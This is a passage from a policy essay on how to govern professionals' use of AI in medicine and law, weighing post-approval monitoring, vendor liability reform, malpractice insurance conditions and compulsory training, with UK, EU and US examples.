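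An approved tool may also get worse after approval. Haris Shuaib, whose company monitors AI in NHS hospitals and so has an interest in the answer, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

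### Governments that want faster adoption

The government that would test these tools also wants hospitals to use them. It aims to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) lists support for that aim among the commission's purposes, alongside safety and attracting investment. In workshops, 78 members of the public gave conditional support, with accuracy as their top priority and human oversight as a critical condition.

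American federal policy combines the same two aims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named health care among the sectors that were especially slow to adopt AI and called for a "try-first" culture. The FDA, as Ueda and colleagues note, has drafted guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their working lives. Judging by the HITECH Act, hospitals would probably adopt AI quickly if Congress or Medicare paid them to use it, whatever the conduct rules required.

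These policies push professionals to use AI, much as clients and rivals do, and limiting the duty of competence would not remove that pressure. The policies would be safer if governments set targets for outcomes, such as fewer late diagnoses, instead of for the number of hospitals that use AI.

### Making vendors pay

Doctors' organisations want more of the liability to fall on the companies that make the tools. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors against claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that clinicians could become a "liability sink", paying for mistakes in software they do not control. In its example, a GP follows an AI system's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, and the patient bleeds so badly that she needs surgery and intensive care. She sues the GP. Suing the developer would be hard because the British law on defective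 products, which dates from 1987, mainly covers physical goods. Medical Protection wants Parliament to make AI a product subject to strict liability.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, bars vendors from limiting their liability by contract, and lets courts presume a defect where the claimant would have great difficulty proving one. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland, but not the rest of the UK, from 9 December 2026. In the UK, the Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out proposals for consultation that would take account of digital products and extend the time limit for suing to 25 years where harm stays hidden.

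A ban on contract terms that limit AI suppliers' liability would help small practices most. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that suppliers sometimes exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. A hospital group can negotiate over such a clause, but a GP usually has to accept it or go without the tool.

Vendors who paid for errors would have more reason to find them before release, so reliable tests might arrive sooner. But professionals would also have less reason to hold back from using AI. Medical Protection lists faster uptake as the first benefit of reform, and members of the MHRA's National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to its minutes.

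Professionals might also check less. If vendor liability reduced a lawyer's share of an error's cost from a fifth to a tenth, the half-hour check in the earlier example would be worth her time only for errors costing more than $150,000, instead of $75,000. The policy would therefore make AI work safer only if vendors removed more errors than professionals stopped catching.

Many mistakes would also fall outside it. Berz points out that even a validated system gives some false results, so one wrong answer does not prove a defect. The existing British act covers personal injury and some property damage, so it would not help a client who lost a lawsuit because her lawyer's AI missed a precedent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

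Ueda and colleagues suggest adding a compensation fund that pays injured patients without proof of negligence, modelled on proposals for self-driving cars. They would pair it with investigators who collect data on accidents and near misses. A fund alone would do little to slow premature adoption, but the investigators could record errors that never lead to a lawsuit.

### Insurance terms

Malpractice insurers could refuse to cover AI work, charge more for it or attach conditions. At The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, chief operating officer Deepika Srivastava advises doctors to obtain informed consent when they use AI and to review AI-written notes for accuracy and completeness, according to Physicians Practice. In England, the NHS has warned GP practices in guidance that they "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from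 AI transcription, Pulse reports.

A condition of coverage would have more force than advice. For example, an insurer could cover a lawyer's AI-assisted briefs only if her research log showed that she had opened every case she cited. This would require little beyond the reading she ought to do anyway, and she could tell a client who wanted a cheaper brief that her policy did not allow it. Insurance could therefore offset pressure from clients, who are not bound by conduct rules. Insurers also see claims from thousands of practices, so they could compare tools far better than one lawyer can.

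But insurers would learn about errors years late, and mostly about those that are already easiest to find. A blanket exclusion would hurt solo practitioners most, since a large firm could negotiate or pay damages itself. The New York lawyer's AI came with a research service she needs, and she might be unable to compensate a client harmed by her mistake. Insurers could also come to see unaided work as the greater risk and charge more for it. That would be reasonable if their claims data showed that AI users made fewer harmful mistakes, but it would be standard-of-care drift if insurers were only copying one another.

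### Compulsory training

The MHRA's commission recommended stronger training for health professionals, and the Royal College of Radiologists plans a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Regulators could go further and make training a condition of using AI, or of keeping a licence.

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training but still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether the training helped. The lawyer who filed unverified AI text in *Leiske v. Kidd* led his firm's AI subcommittee. Training alone is therefore unlikely to stop professionals from adopting AI faster than they check it.

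Twenty hours of training would cost a solo lawyer $8,000 worth of her time if she charges $400 an hour, and under New York's bar guidance she should not bill clients for it. A firm with 500 lawyers would lose the same hours for each of them, but it could prepare one course for everyone and have colleagues cover for those in training. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that institutions should share the work of training instead of leaving it to individual clinicians, but a solo practitioner has no institution to share it with unless her professional body takes on that role.

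The content of training matters as well as the hours. Practice on cases with planted errors would give professionals feedback they rarely get in ordinary work, because nobody tells a doctor about a mistake that went unnoticed. Ueda and colleagues also want doctors to remain able to diagnose without AI, and a course could support this with regular unaided cases. Lectures about last year's failures could do harm if they taught lawyers to check only for invented cases. A regulator would need to retest professionals on current tools, since a certificate earned on an old tool could make a lawyer seem competent to use software whose errors she has never seen.
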